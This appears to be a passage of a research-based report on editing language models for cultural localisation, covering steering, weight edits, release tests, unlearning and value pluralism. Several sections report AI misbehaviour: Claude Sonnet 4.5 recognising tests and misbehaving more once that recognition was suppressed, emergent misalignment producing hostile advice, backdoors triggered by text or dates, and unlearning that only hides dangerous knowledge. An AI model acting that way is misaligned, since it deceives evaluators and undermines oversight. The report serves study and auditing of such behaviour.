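where k is the strength. The subtraction removes what both copies learned. Suppose the company trains one copy on Ethiopian answers and the other on American answers to the same questions. Both copies learn to answer briefly, which the company does not want. If the first number measures a change towards Ethiopian content and the second a change towards brevity, the copies might change by (2, 3) and (−1, 3). The difference is (3, 0), so the habit of answering briefly cancels out.

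The researchers tested weight arithmetic on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It changed the content of the answers more than activation steering did. In another experiment, they trained a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then gave it harmful requests worded like those problems. Weight arithmetic made the model refuse these requests, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Ordinary training on a mixture of mathematics problems and refusals also worked surprisingly well, so the advantage of weight arithmetic over good retraining is less clear than its advantage over steering.

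According to *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, the method often achieves more control than activation steering before it damages general abilities. But the researchers checked for side effects only with multiple-choice questions, compared the method with few other kinds of steering, and did not test cultural knowledge. The Ethiopian company could still try it cheaply, because the unedited chatbot would supply the American answers for free. In the illustrative example, training a second adapter would take about another minute, and the company would not have to find any neurons.

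### When to look inside the model

Similar comparisons influenced one of the largest interpretability teams. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind changed its approach. Progress on explaining models' computations in detail had been slow and hard to measure, and simple linear probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests. The team now prefers to start with a practical problem, agree on a measure of success, and try the simplest method first, even if it is a prompt.

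In one case at Anthropic, this approach still led researchers to a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. Telling the model that a test scenario was real might have made it more suspicious. The researchers instead used steering to weaken the activations linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often.

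The Ethiopian company has an easier problem, because it can truthfully tell the chatbot that the user lives in Ethiopia. If the chatbot still gives American answers with both an adapter and a prompt, activation patching on a few dozen questions could show whether the model contains local answers but defaults to the wrong country, or lacks local answers altogether. This test would cost far less than a full map of culture neurons, and it would show the company whether there are local answers for an edit to bring out before it pays for one.

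## Testing an edit for damage, hidden knowledge and reversal

Suppose activation patching shows that the Ethiopian company's chatbot has local answers it doesn't use. The company edits the model, and the model's score on the 200 questions kept for the final test rises from 55% to 75%, with the country named in the prompt both times. The edit works on questions like those used to make it, but the company still has to find out what else changed and whether the gain will last.

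### Nine tests before release

The limits in this table are examples. The company should set its own before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse a failure.

| Test | Fault it exposes | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random edits of the same size | Choosing the neurons achieved nothing | A random edit gains as much |
| Reworded prompts | The edit depends on the wording of the questions | Less than half the gain remains |
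| Other languages | Amharic improves while English, Oromo or mixed sentences get worse | Any language loses more than 5 points or produces more harmful answers |
| Related cultures | Ethiopian answers spread to Eritrea or Somalia | Any culture loses more than 5 points |
| General ability | The edited neurons also support reasoning or writing | Scores fall by more than 2 points, or judges clearly prefer the unedited model's writing |
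| Over-refusal | The edit disturbs neurons that control refusals | Refusals of harmless requests rise by more than 2 points, or harmful answers increase |
| Long conversations | The effect fades or builds up | Late answers get worse by more than they do in the unedited model |
| Several edits together | Edits undo one another | Any edit loses more than a quarter of its gain |
| Further fine-tuning | Ordinary training reverses the edit or weakens safety | More than half the gain disappears, or harmful answers increase |

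The company picks 20 random sets of neurons, matching the number the real edit changes in each layer, and trains and tunes each set the same way as the real edit. If the choice of neurons made no difference, the real edit would still score best of the 21 about 5% of the time. If a random set does as well as the real edit, the search for culture neurons contributed nothing, and an ordinary adapter would be simpler to maintain.

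Reworded prompts should include requests that need the same knowledge for another purpose, such as planning food for a school trip. Tests in other languages should include harmful requests even if the edit concerns only food, because Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons differ between languages.

Testing a model's general ability after an edit requires written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing. By comparing their steering vector, which they built from a probe, with random directions, they also found that it worked no better.

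The test should include long conversations, where a slight drift can build up because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. It should also include a change of subject. If the user says halfway through that she is cooking for Kenyan guests, the chatbot should stop recommending Ethiopian dishes.

Small limits need large tests. A rise of 2 points in refusals is only four requests out of 200, which chance can easily produce, so the company needs at least 1,000 harmless requests for that test. Testing many cultures creates the opposite problem. If each of 16 cultures has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, the chance that at least one does is

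1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The company should therefore repeat a failed test with new questions, and stop the release if the loss appears again.

### An average that hides a loss

Suppose the company writes 100 questions for each of 16 countries and tests the chatbot before and after the edit.

| Country | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 55 | 75 |
| Eritrea | 48 | 30 |
| Average of the other 14 | 61 | 62 |
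| Average of all 16 | 59.8 | 60.8 |

The overall average rises by one point, and scores for 15 of the 16 countries could have improved, but the chatbot has lost more than a third of its correct answers about Eritrea. Weighting the average by the number of users would make this loss even harder to see, since few of the company's users live there.

Comparing each Eritrean answer before and after the edit shows whether the loss is real. Suppose 22 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect on Eritrea, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The company should look at the 22 answers before it repairs the edit. If most of them now name Ethiopian dishes, the edit affected a related culture, and a smaller strength or a penalty for changing Eritrean answers might help. If the new answers are unrelated or garbled, the edit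 damaged something more general.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

The random edits test an assumption behind much work on targeted editing, that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right.

They located each fact with causal tracing. When the model read "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. If the probability rose to 0.462, the tracing effect would be

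(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. The researchers then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, the edit's score is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

The correlation between tracing effects and edit scores was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing identified good places to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

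These percentages are less dramatic than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening a correct one. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

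Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing may correctly show where information travels while the model answers, without showing where a developer can best change the answer. The experiments used short English prompts, an old model and simple facts, so the result may not apply to other behaviours.

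Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness. They used a probe to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the selected and random sets both did about as well as training throughout the model. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five worked as well as full training, and none of the five had stood out in the probe's ranking. The selected heads had done better under simple steering because it was a poor way to make the edit.

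Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model and the task. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with the success of edits across layers in models that fill in blanked-out words instead of always predicting the next one. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, trained only the parts of a model that belonged to a task's circuit. For arithmetic, training 800 selected weight matrices worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random ones. The researchers explain this by showing that circuits change during training, so a circuit identified beforehand goes out of date. Attention circuits changed much more than MLP circuits. Selecting parts from a circuit identified after a trial round of training gave clearly better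 results.

Training the selected parts had a small advantage for forgetting biological knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs. The model then got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong and 45.7% of other questions right, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% after training random parts. This is more encouraging for cultural facts than for skills such as arithmetic, but a two-point gain would not justify a long search for the right parts.

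Choosing where to edit may matter more for limiting damage. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) used activation patching to find the parts of Qwen3-8B that support dangerous knowledge, then changed a small share of the weights there. The model's average score on questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while it kept 95.8% of its general ability. An ordinary method that trained the whole model reached a similar score but kept only 87.4%. Their method also steers each update away from directions that matter for general ability, so the difference can't be attributed to location alone. Limiting the size of the edit helped too. Raising the limit from 1% to 5% of the weights lowered the score by only 2.4 more points, but general ability fell from 96.1% to 91.8%.

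Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can only check one localisation method against another. In *LACUNA* (2026), researchers avoid this problem by choosing which weights will hold certain facts before the model learns them. They can then test whether a localisation method finds those weights.

For the Ethiopian company, these results weaken the argument that an edit needs few examples because it targets the right neurons. Much of the benefit may come from changing only a few weights, wherever they are. The company can use a map such as CULNIG's to pick layers to try and related cultures to test, but it should choose where to make the final edit by making trial edits in several layers and comparing the gains and the damage.

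### Knowledge that a model hides

An edit that suppresses something can fail without a normal test showing it, because the model may still have knowledge it no longer displays. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which means changing a model so that it forgets something, such as how to attack computer systems. Researchers often measure unlearning with the multiple-choice test WMDP. A score near 25%, which is what guessing among four options would produce, looks like success.

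In their November 2026 study of neurons in safety work, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone unlearning. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives details of their experiments in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

The researchers first rescored the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of having it pick A, B, C or D. A model might fail to pick the letter C but still give the text of answer C a probability three times as high as any other. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of these models looked close to guessing when they had to choose a letter.

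The researchers then compared neurons before and after unlearning to see how the models hid the answers, and found two mechanisms. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the normal test, had in effect installed a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Reading such text scrambled the model's internal calculations. Four other methods let the correct answer form in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by making neurons that are active on almost any text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times as strongly in one method.

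Undoing these changes gave the strongest evidence. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back into first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions. Removing that shift increased how often the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

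A high rank alone could come from recognising which answer sounds right, as in the multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge. Restoring neurons is better evidence that the knowledge survived. It does put part of the original model back, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions. In a companion experiment by Shone and Dunlap, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Removing one direction adds no cybersecurity facts, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model. In the nine models that did not rank most answers first, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be hidden in a way this test could not detect.

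Other researchers have recovered knowledge without looking inside the model. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models should have forgotten. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on different facts that could not be worked out from the training facts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reports that changed questions and strategic prompts brought back information that models seemed to have forgotten in standard tests. This worked in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

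The location of an edit may affect how much knowledge it leaves hidden in the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesizes that editing the layers where a model looks up a fact is safer than editing the later layers that extract the answer. Editing the later layers leaves the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker might find another way to reach it. That would fit the models in which the answer formed and then disappeared.

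Neurons can also have backups, which only become important once other neurons are switched off. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, repeatedly switches off the safety neurons it finds and searches again. Each round can reveal more backups. A company that wants to remove a behaviour should repeat its search in the same way.

The Ethiopian company might run into this problem if it suppresses American answers. Its chatbot could pass a test about snacks but still suggest peanut-butter crackers when a user asks for a shopping list. Suppression can also cause new errors even when it works. When Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons that help recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American author. The company therefore has to read the answers that replace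 the suppressed ones, because a dish from a neighbouring country would be just as wrong and harder to notice.

### Using neurons to audit a changed model

Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models, which worked about as well as trained methods. They also used neurons to detect unwanted text and to find out what training had changed. They needed no labelled examples to select the neurons. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

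The audit used 68 adapters. Of these, 58 gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts or assuming the user's gender, and the other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to identify any hidden behaviour in each model without knowing how the model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Correct audits (%) |
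|---|---|
| The model's answers only | 40 |
| Answers, plus steering along the directions that training changed most | 61 |
| Both of these, plus information about the neurons | 75 |

One model discussed Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the answers. With information about the neurons, the auditor still identified the behaviour in all three attempts. Shone and Dunlap think this works because fine-tuning reuses neurons that acquired their functions during the original training. If a neuron already promotes words for Israeli food, the auditor can interpret a change in when it fires.

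A real audit would be harder. The researchers knew what each adapter did, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 marked the answers using the training descriptions. Even with the best tools, a quarter of the audits failed. The method could still help the Ethiopian company if it trains an adapter or starts from a model that a stranger has modified, because it can compare the modified model's neurons with the original's.

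### Narrow changes with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour far beyond that task, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code.

A likely explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character. Making it act more like a malicious character can reduce errors on every training example at once, so training may strengthen that character as well as the particular habit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation, and so does Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons.

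Training only a few weights can still change a model's behavior on many subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports it both with one adapter and with adapters throughout the model.

Editing a single neuron can change something as general as how a model identifies itself. The *Neuron Persona Library* contains Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. These pushes were extreme, often longer than the residual stream, and another model classified the replies without human checks. A strange answer to one question also isn't evidence of malice.

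Researchers disagree somewhat about how stable emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers first found that a few good examples removed it almost immediately, but much of this result depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After correcting for length, they could make the same model misaligned and aligned again several times. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions several other quick ways to realign a model, but still considers emergent misalignment an easy way to misalign one deliberately.

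Editing the misalignment out afterwards may be difficult. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three weight edits that all failed. All three relied on the same set of directions, which barely overlapped with the direction of the misalignment, so the edits were less independent than they seem. Suppressing a direction while the model ran removed about a third of the effect. Interventions during training worked better but reduced some general ability, and suppression could also leave behaviour that still appeared when a trigger was present.

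It is unclear how far this applies to cultural edits, because these experiments used harmful training examples rather than harmless ones such as answers about Ethiopian snacks. Nobody appears to have checked a cultural edit for emergent misalignment. The company can do so with little effort by asking the chatbot 100 open questions about money, power, relationships and its own role, before and after the edit, and having people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. It should also keep the original weights. If W is the original matrix and Δ the edit, subtracting Δ from W + Δ restores W exactly, if no further training has taken place since the edit.

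### Later training and further edits

Further training can undo an edit, even if the training has a different purpose. For example, models became less safe after other developers adapted them. Das and Roy tested a harder case for edits that remove knowledge, in which the edited model is trained on the same subject again. Their edited models relearned the dangerous material more slowly than models treated with most other methods, but their scores still rose substantially. Das and Roy describe this as delaying recovery without preventing it.

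Caution is also warranted because circuits move during training. An edit to a few attention heads could stay in the weights while the model comes to rely on different heads. Edits to cultural facts may be more durable because MLP circuits move less, but the studies of culture neurons did not test whether an edit survives later training.

The company should therefore train a copy of the edited chatbot on its next planned task, such as answering customer complaints, and run all the tests again. It also needs to give the unedited model the same training for comparison, as the forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* does. Suppose the edited chatbot falls from 75% to 65% on the Ethiopian questions and the unedited one falls from 55% to 50%. The training has then reduced the edit's benefit from 20 points to 15. Without the comparison, the company might blame the edit for the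 whole ten-point loss.

Several edits can also interfere with each other. If the activations for questions about Ethiopian breakfasts and Ethiopian snacks have an overlap of c = 0.6, using ROME to write the breakfast answer after the snack answer disturbs the snack answer by 60% of the second change. The company could avoid this by calculating both edits together. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes it wants in the two outputs, and the activations have length 1, the contribution for snacks becomes

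a₁ = (d₁ − c d₂) / (1 − c²)

and the contribution for breakfasts has the same form with d₁ and d₂ exchanged. Both answers are then exact, but the edit is larger. If the desired changes have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, each contribution has a length of 1.8 for c = 0.6 and about 14 for c = 0.95. Larger contributions disturb other text more. Cultural edits are therefore a difficult case, because a company correcting one country's customs makes many edits to closely related questions.

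Damage can accumulate over many edits. In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME and MEMIT to edit models one fact after another. The models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, until their performance suddenly collapsed. Methods such as AlphaEdit try to prevent this. Different kinds of edit can also combine well, as Syed's edit did with GPT-6 Astra's edit for mathematics, but one successful pair is weak evidence that a hundred cultural corrections would combine well too.

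The company should add its planned edits in small groups and test all the earlier edits after each group. If the chatbot starts to lose the improvements from earlier edits, the company can return to the original weights and calculate all the edits together, or train one adapter on all the examples.

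## Stereotypes, lost diversity and the question of who decides

An edit can pass all nine tests and still do harm, because most of those tests depend on a question having a right answer, and many questions about a culture don't have one. If the Ethiopian company edits its chatbot to talk about family, religion or politics as Ethiopians would, it has to decide which Ethiopians the chatbot should talk like.

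### How an average becomes a single opinion

Suppose 60% of people in a country think grown children should live near their parents, and 40% think they should live wherever they like. The company builds a steering vector from these people's answers. If the first view counts as +1 and the second as −1, their average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Nobody in the country is at 0.2. A country where everyone leaned slightly towards the first view would produce the same number, so the vector contains no information about the disagreement. Adding it to a neutral model makes the first view slightly more probable on every run. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then express the first view every time, and never the view of the other 40% of the population.

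Letting the model pick answers at random according to their probabilities helps only if the strength is right. Suppose a strength of 1 raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 60%, which matches the population. If the effect on the log odds is proportional to the strength, a strength of 5 raises it to 88% and a strength of 10 to 98%.

Tuning for accuracy makes this worse. If the model gives the first view with probability p, the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is

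0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The score is 52% when the model matches the population and 60% when it ignores the minority, so a developer who picks the strength with the best score will pick one that is too high.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this field, treats steering a model towards a group and reproducing the spread of opinion within that group as separate goals. Most existing tests of cultural knowledge can't detect when a model fails at the second goal. CulturalBench, for example, leaves out questions that divide local people. This is sensible for testing facts, but it means the benchmark can't show whether an edit has erased those disagreements.

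*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) distinguishes flattening, which is any narrow picture of a culture, from stereotyping, which is a narrow picture made up of stock traits. A chatbot flattens Ethiopia if it always repeats the majority's view of family life, and stereotypes it if it also brings coffee ceremonies into every answer about the country.

### What fine-tuning does to the spread of answers

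Most of the evidence on flattening concerns fine-tuning. In *Aligned but Flattened* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and Zhang fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from the World Values Survey. They then gave each model details such as the age, region and education of 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries, and had it answer 31 questions as each respondent.

They compared two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a question with n ordered options using the similarity

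S = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (n − 1)

On a four-point scale, answers one step apart have a similarity of 0.67. If the options have no order, similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it is imitating. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. The researchers multiplied both scores by 100.

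In all six models, fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points and lowered diversity. The table gives the range across the models, including versions trained without data from the United States and Australia.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer (%) | 39–42 | 46–58 | 50 |
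| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

The trade-off between alignment and diversity appears when each model is compared with its own earlier version. Among the fine-tuned models, the better aligned ones were not reliably less diverse, so low diversity isn't simply a result of high alignment. The diversity score also compares only people from different countries, which means it can't directly show whether a model has erased a 40% minority within one country. The small number of options chosen suggests that a model would erase such a minority.

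After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 gave almost the same answer to a question whoever it was imitating, but this was the most common human answer less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models fall back on majority opinion therefore describes only part of what happened. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". The researchers describe this as a retreat to a safe middle option, but it scored worse than always answering "somewhat" would have, because when more than half of people choose one option, always giving that option produces the best possible alignment score.

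The results for Nigeria are also mixed. Fine-tuning lowered one Qwen model's alignment with its worst-matched Nigerian group from 51.5 to 37.6. Alignment with each model's worst-matched group improved in three of the six models with the full training data, but fell in all six when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

The researchers had the models give their most probable answer every time, which would turn even a perfect 60/40 split into a single opinion and could by itself explain the lost diversity. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested this explanation on two other models fine-tuned on the same survey and found that minority answers had become improbable in the larger model itself. When that model chose answers at random according to their probabilities, only 3.7% of its answers changed.

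Ziaei measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. The most accurate model had a ratio of 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70–0.87 for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Much of the loss happened before any training on the survey. Ordinary training to follow instructions lowered the ratio of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised its accuracy by less than one point.

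The accuracy scores show the same pattern as the 60/40 example. The best model predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly. Always giving each country's most common answer, with no variation within a country, would have scored 63.2%.

### Fewer active neurons

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. For each question, they listed the 100 most active MLP neurons in every layer, then combined the lists for all questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on a model's original list remained after fine-tuning. There were usually less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons on the original list, and only about a quarter as many in one Qwen model. The fine-tuned models therefore answered cultural questions with a smaller and mostly different set of neurons.

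The researchers attribute the flattening to training, which tends to find simple solutions that use few dimensions and so leave too little room to represent many different groups. However, the smaller set of active neurons could be a result of the flattening rather than its cause. A model that gives everyone the same answer has less to compute, so fewer neurons would be active whatever caused the uniformity. The researchers did not test this by switching neurons on or off, and they say their analysis does not establish a cause.

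### Whether targeted edits flatten less

If the only problem were too few dimensions, a targeted edit should do worse than fine-tuning, because a steering vector shifts activations along one direction and ROME makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix.

But a steering vector also leaves existing differences in place. If a and b are the model's activations for two different Ethiopians, adding the same vector v to both gives

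(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b

The difference disappears only if v is strong enough to outweigh it, as in the earlier example of the food and sport questions. A weak vector may therefore preserve more variety than fine-tuning, and a strong one may preserve less. Khanuja and colleagues found that steering produced rarer cultural references than prompting, which also suggests that steering doesn't necessarily reduce variety, although rare references are not the same as a realistic range of opinions.

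The best evidence comes from *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made a vector for each value of attributes such as religion, occupation and social class, rather than one vector per country. To simulate a person, they added the vectors for that person's attributes, plus random noise so that two people with the same profile could answer differently. They also described the person in the prompt and added a vector for a randomly chosen language.

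They simulated 100 respondents drawn from the whole World Values Survey. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one, and the entropy gap measures how much the two distributions differ in variety. Lower is better for both.

| Method | KL divergence | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Prompt describing the person | 0.81 | 0.38 |
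| Ordinary steering with persona vectors | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Full method | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Full method without noise | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Ordinary steering did worse than a good prompt, while steering with many vectors and added noise did much better than both. A targeted edit can therefore preserve variety if the developer designs it to, but one average vector per country does this poorly.

Noise can make a model's answers as varied as a population's without reflecting which groups hold which views. Suppose 90% of townspeople and 30% of villagers hold the first view, and the two groups are the same size, so the country is split 60/40. If the model's score in favour of the first view is 0.25 for everyone, noise with a standard deviation of 1 also produces a 60/40 split, but it does so in both the towns and the villages. The entropy gap can't detect this error. It can't even detect a complete reversal,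 because 40/60 has the same entropy as 60/40. The 100 respondents also came from many countries, so the experiment doesn't show that the method preserves the views of minorities within a single country.

Prompting a model instead of editing its internal parts also risks stereotyping people. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a short demographic profile of each survey respondent. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The rate was 83% for the largest Qwen model, compared with about 50% for people. For a smaller Qwen model, the rate was 69%, even though the profile made its answers less accurate.

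Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 81% to 32%. Part of that drop may come from worse predictions, since wrong answers can also be further from the centre. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports better results from representing several perspectives within each group. On questions where no answer had more than 60% support, the methods it was compared with tended to concentrate their answers on one option.

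The Ethiopian company can avoid this problem more easily because its chatbot doesn't have to imitate anyone. When a user asks what Ethiopians think about a question that divides them, the chatbot can say that they disagree and roughly how.

### When a local norm and a safety rule disagree

Suppose a man asks the chatbot to help him secretly track his wife's phone, and most people in his country think a husband should always know where his wife is. An edit that moved the model towards local opinion might make it more willing to help, but a rule against secret surveillance would require it to refuse.

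An edit can create such a conflict by accident. Dang and colleagues' vector for secular or traditional values also moved models along the dimension from survival to self-expression, which includes questions such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. A company that only wanted its chatbot to take religion more seriously could therefore make it more hostile to gay users.

OpenAI favours minimum standards that apply everywhere, with local variation allowed above them. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes adapting ChatGPT to individual countries, with a pilot for students in Estonia. No version may enable persecution or mass surveillance, among other harms. Localization may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why.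 OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for its models, similarly does not allow localization to change most principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

The best argument for this position is that most cultural differences, such as what people eat or how they address their elders, threaten nobody, so making them uniform would protect no one. A few fixed rules, however, can protect people from serious harm anywhere. It is hard to decide which rules belong in that minimum, and in this case one American company decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns against a developer "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

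Supporters of local choice argue that people who live with a chatbot's answers understand the local situation better than a distant developer does, and bear the consequences of its mistakes. Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro argues in *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, that major models show users in Senegal their own country through the French language and colonial history. The Masakhane Research Foundation, which has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, lets local communities manage research and development. India's BharatGen project built its own model, with a quarter of the training text in Indian languages.

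These projects come closest to full local choice, but they ask for local ownership and do not argue that local norms should override rules against serious harm. Local ownership also doesn't settle who makes decisions for the local population. Communications of the ACM notes that people may dispute who governs a local model and what it should contain. In a country divided 60/40 on an issue, "local choice" could mean what the majority, the government or whoever paid for the model wants.

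One standard for all would protect the woman in the example wherever she lived, even where most of her neighbours side with her husband. It would also be easier to test, because the list of required refusals would be the same in every language. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets such a standard for rights in general, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) applied it to chatbots. The study asked five older models questions from the World Values Survey, then used language models to check the answers against the Universal Declaration and charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab region and Africa. Models whose answers were less like those of WEIRD countries were 2–4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender. Some models agreed with the statement about husbands.

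The difference is small compared with the judges' errors, since manual checks found them 91% accurate. The five models also differ in many ways besides their values, so the study doesn't show that adapting a given model to another culture would make it less respectful of rights. The use of regional charters partly answers the objection that human rights are a Western standard. Zhou and colleagues want models to represent more cultures as well as protect rights, so their position is closer to a common minimum than to complete uniformity.

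For the Ethiopian company, a common minimum is the most practical of the three, because the chatbot can then describe a norm without acting on it. It can explain that many people expect a husband to know where his wife is, and still refuse to help a husband track his wife secretly. After every edit, the company should therefore use separate questions to test whether the chatbot can describe the norms and whether it will help someone act on them.

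### Cheap political tailoring

The same techniques can change what a model says about politics. *These neurons control territorial claims* (Benson, October 2026) presents an interactive map of who owns selected territories, according to the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. A visitor can choose one of 14 neurons and see how turning it up or down changes some territories from one country's flag to another's or to a symbol for "disputed".

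This is one person's small demonstration. Benson chose the prompts that accompany the map to make each neuron's influence visible, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would notice a change. They also don't show that these neurons are specific to territory, since pushing a single neuron hard can produce many kinds of strange answers, as in the *Neuron Persona Library*.

The demonstration still matters because the change is so easy to make. Once someone has found a suitable neuron, they can alter it by changing a single number, and software could set that number according to each user's location. Two people on opposite sides of a border could ask the same question and each get the answer their own government prefers.

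A hidden instruction in the prompt could do this even more easily, but users sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions. An edit is harder to discover this way because it leaves no text in the prompt. Dang and colleagues warn that steering could also push a model away from a population's views or make a minority view dominant. They advise against using their vectors without human oversight.

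### Participation, records and independent tests

Banerjee and colleagues recommend that communities help define harm and supply the preferences used in training, because local annotators notice offensive answers that toxicity tests miss. How a company combines their judgements matters as much as whom it asks. If five people judge each answer and the company keeps only the majority verdict, it repeats the 60/40 mistake. It should recruit people from different regions, religions and age groups, keep their individual judgements, and let them object to an edit before release.

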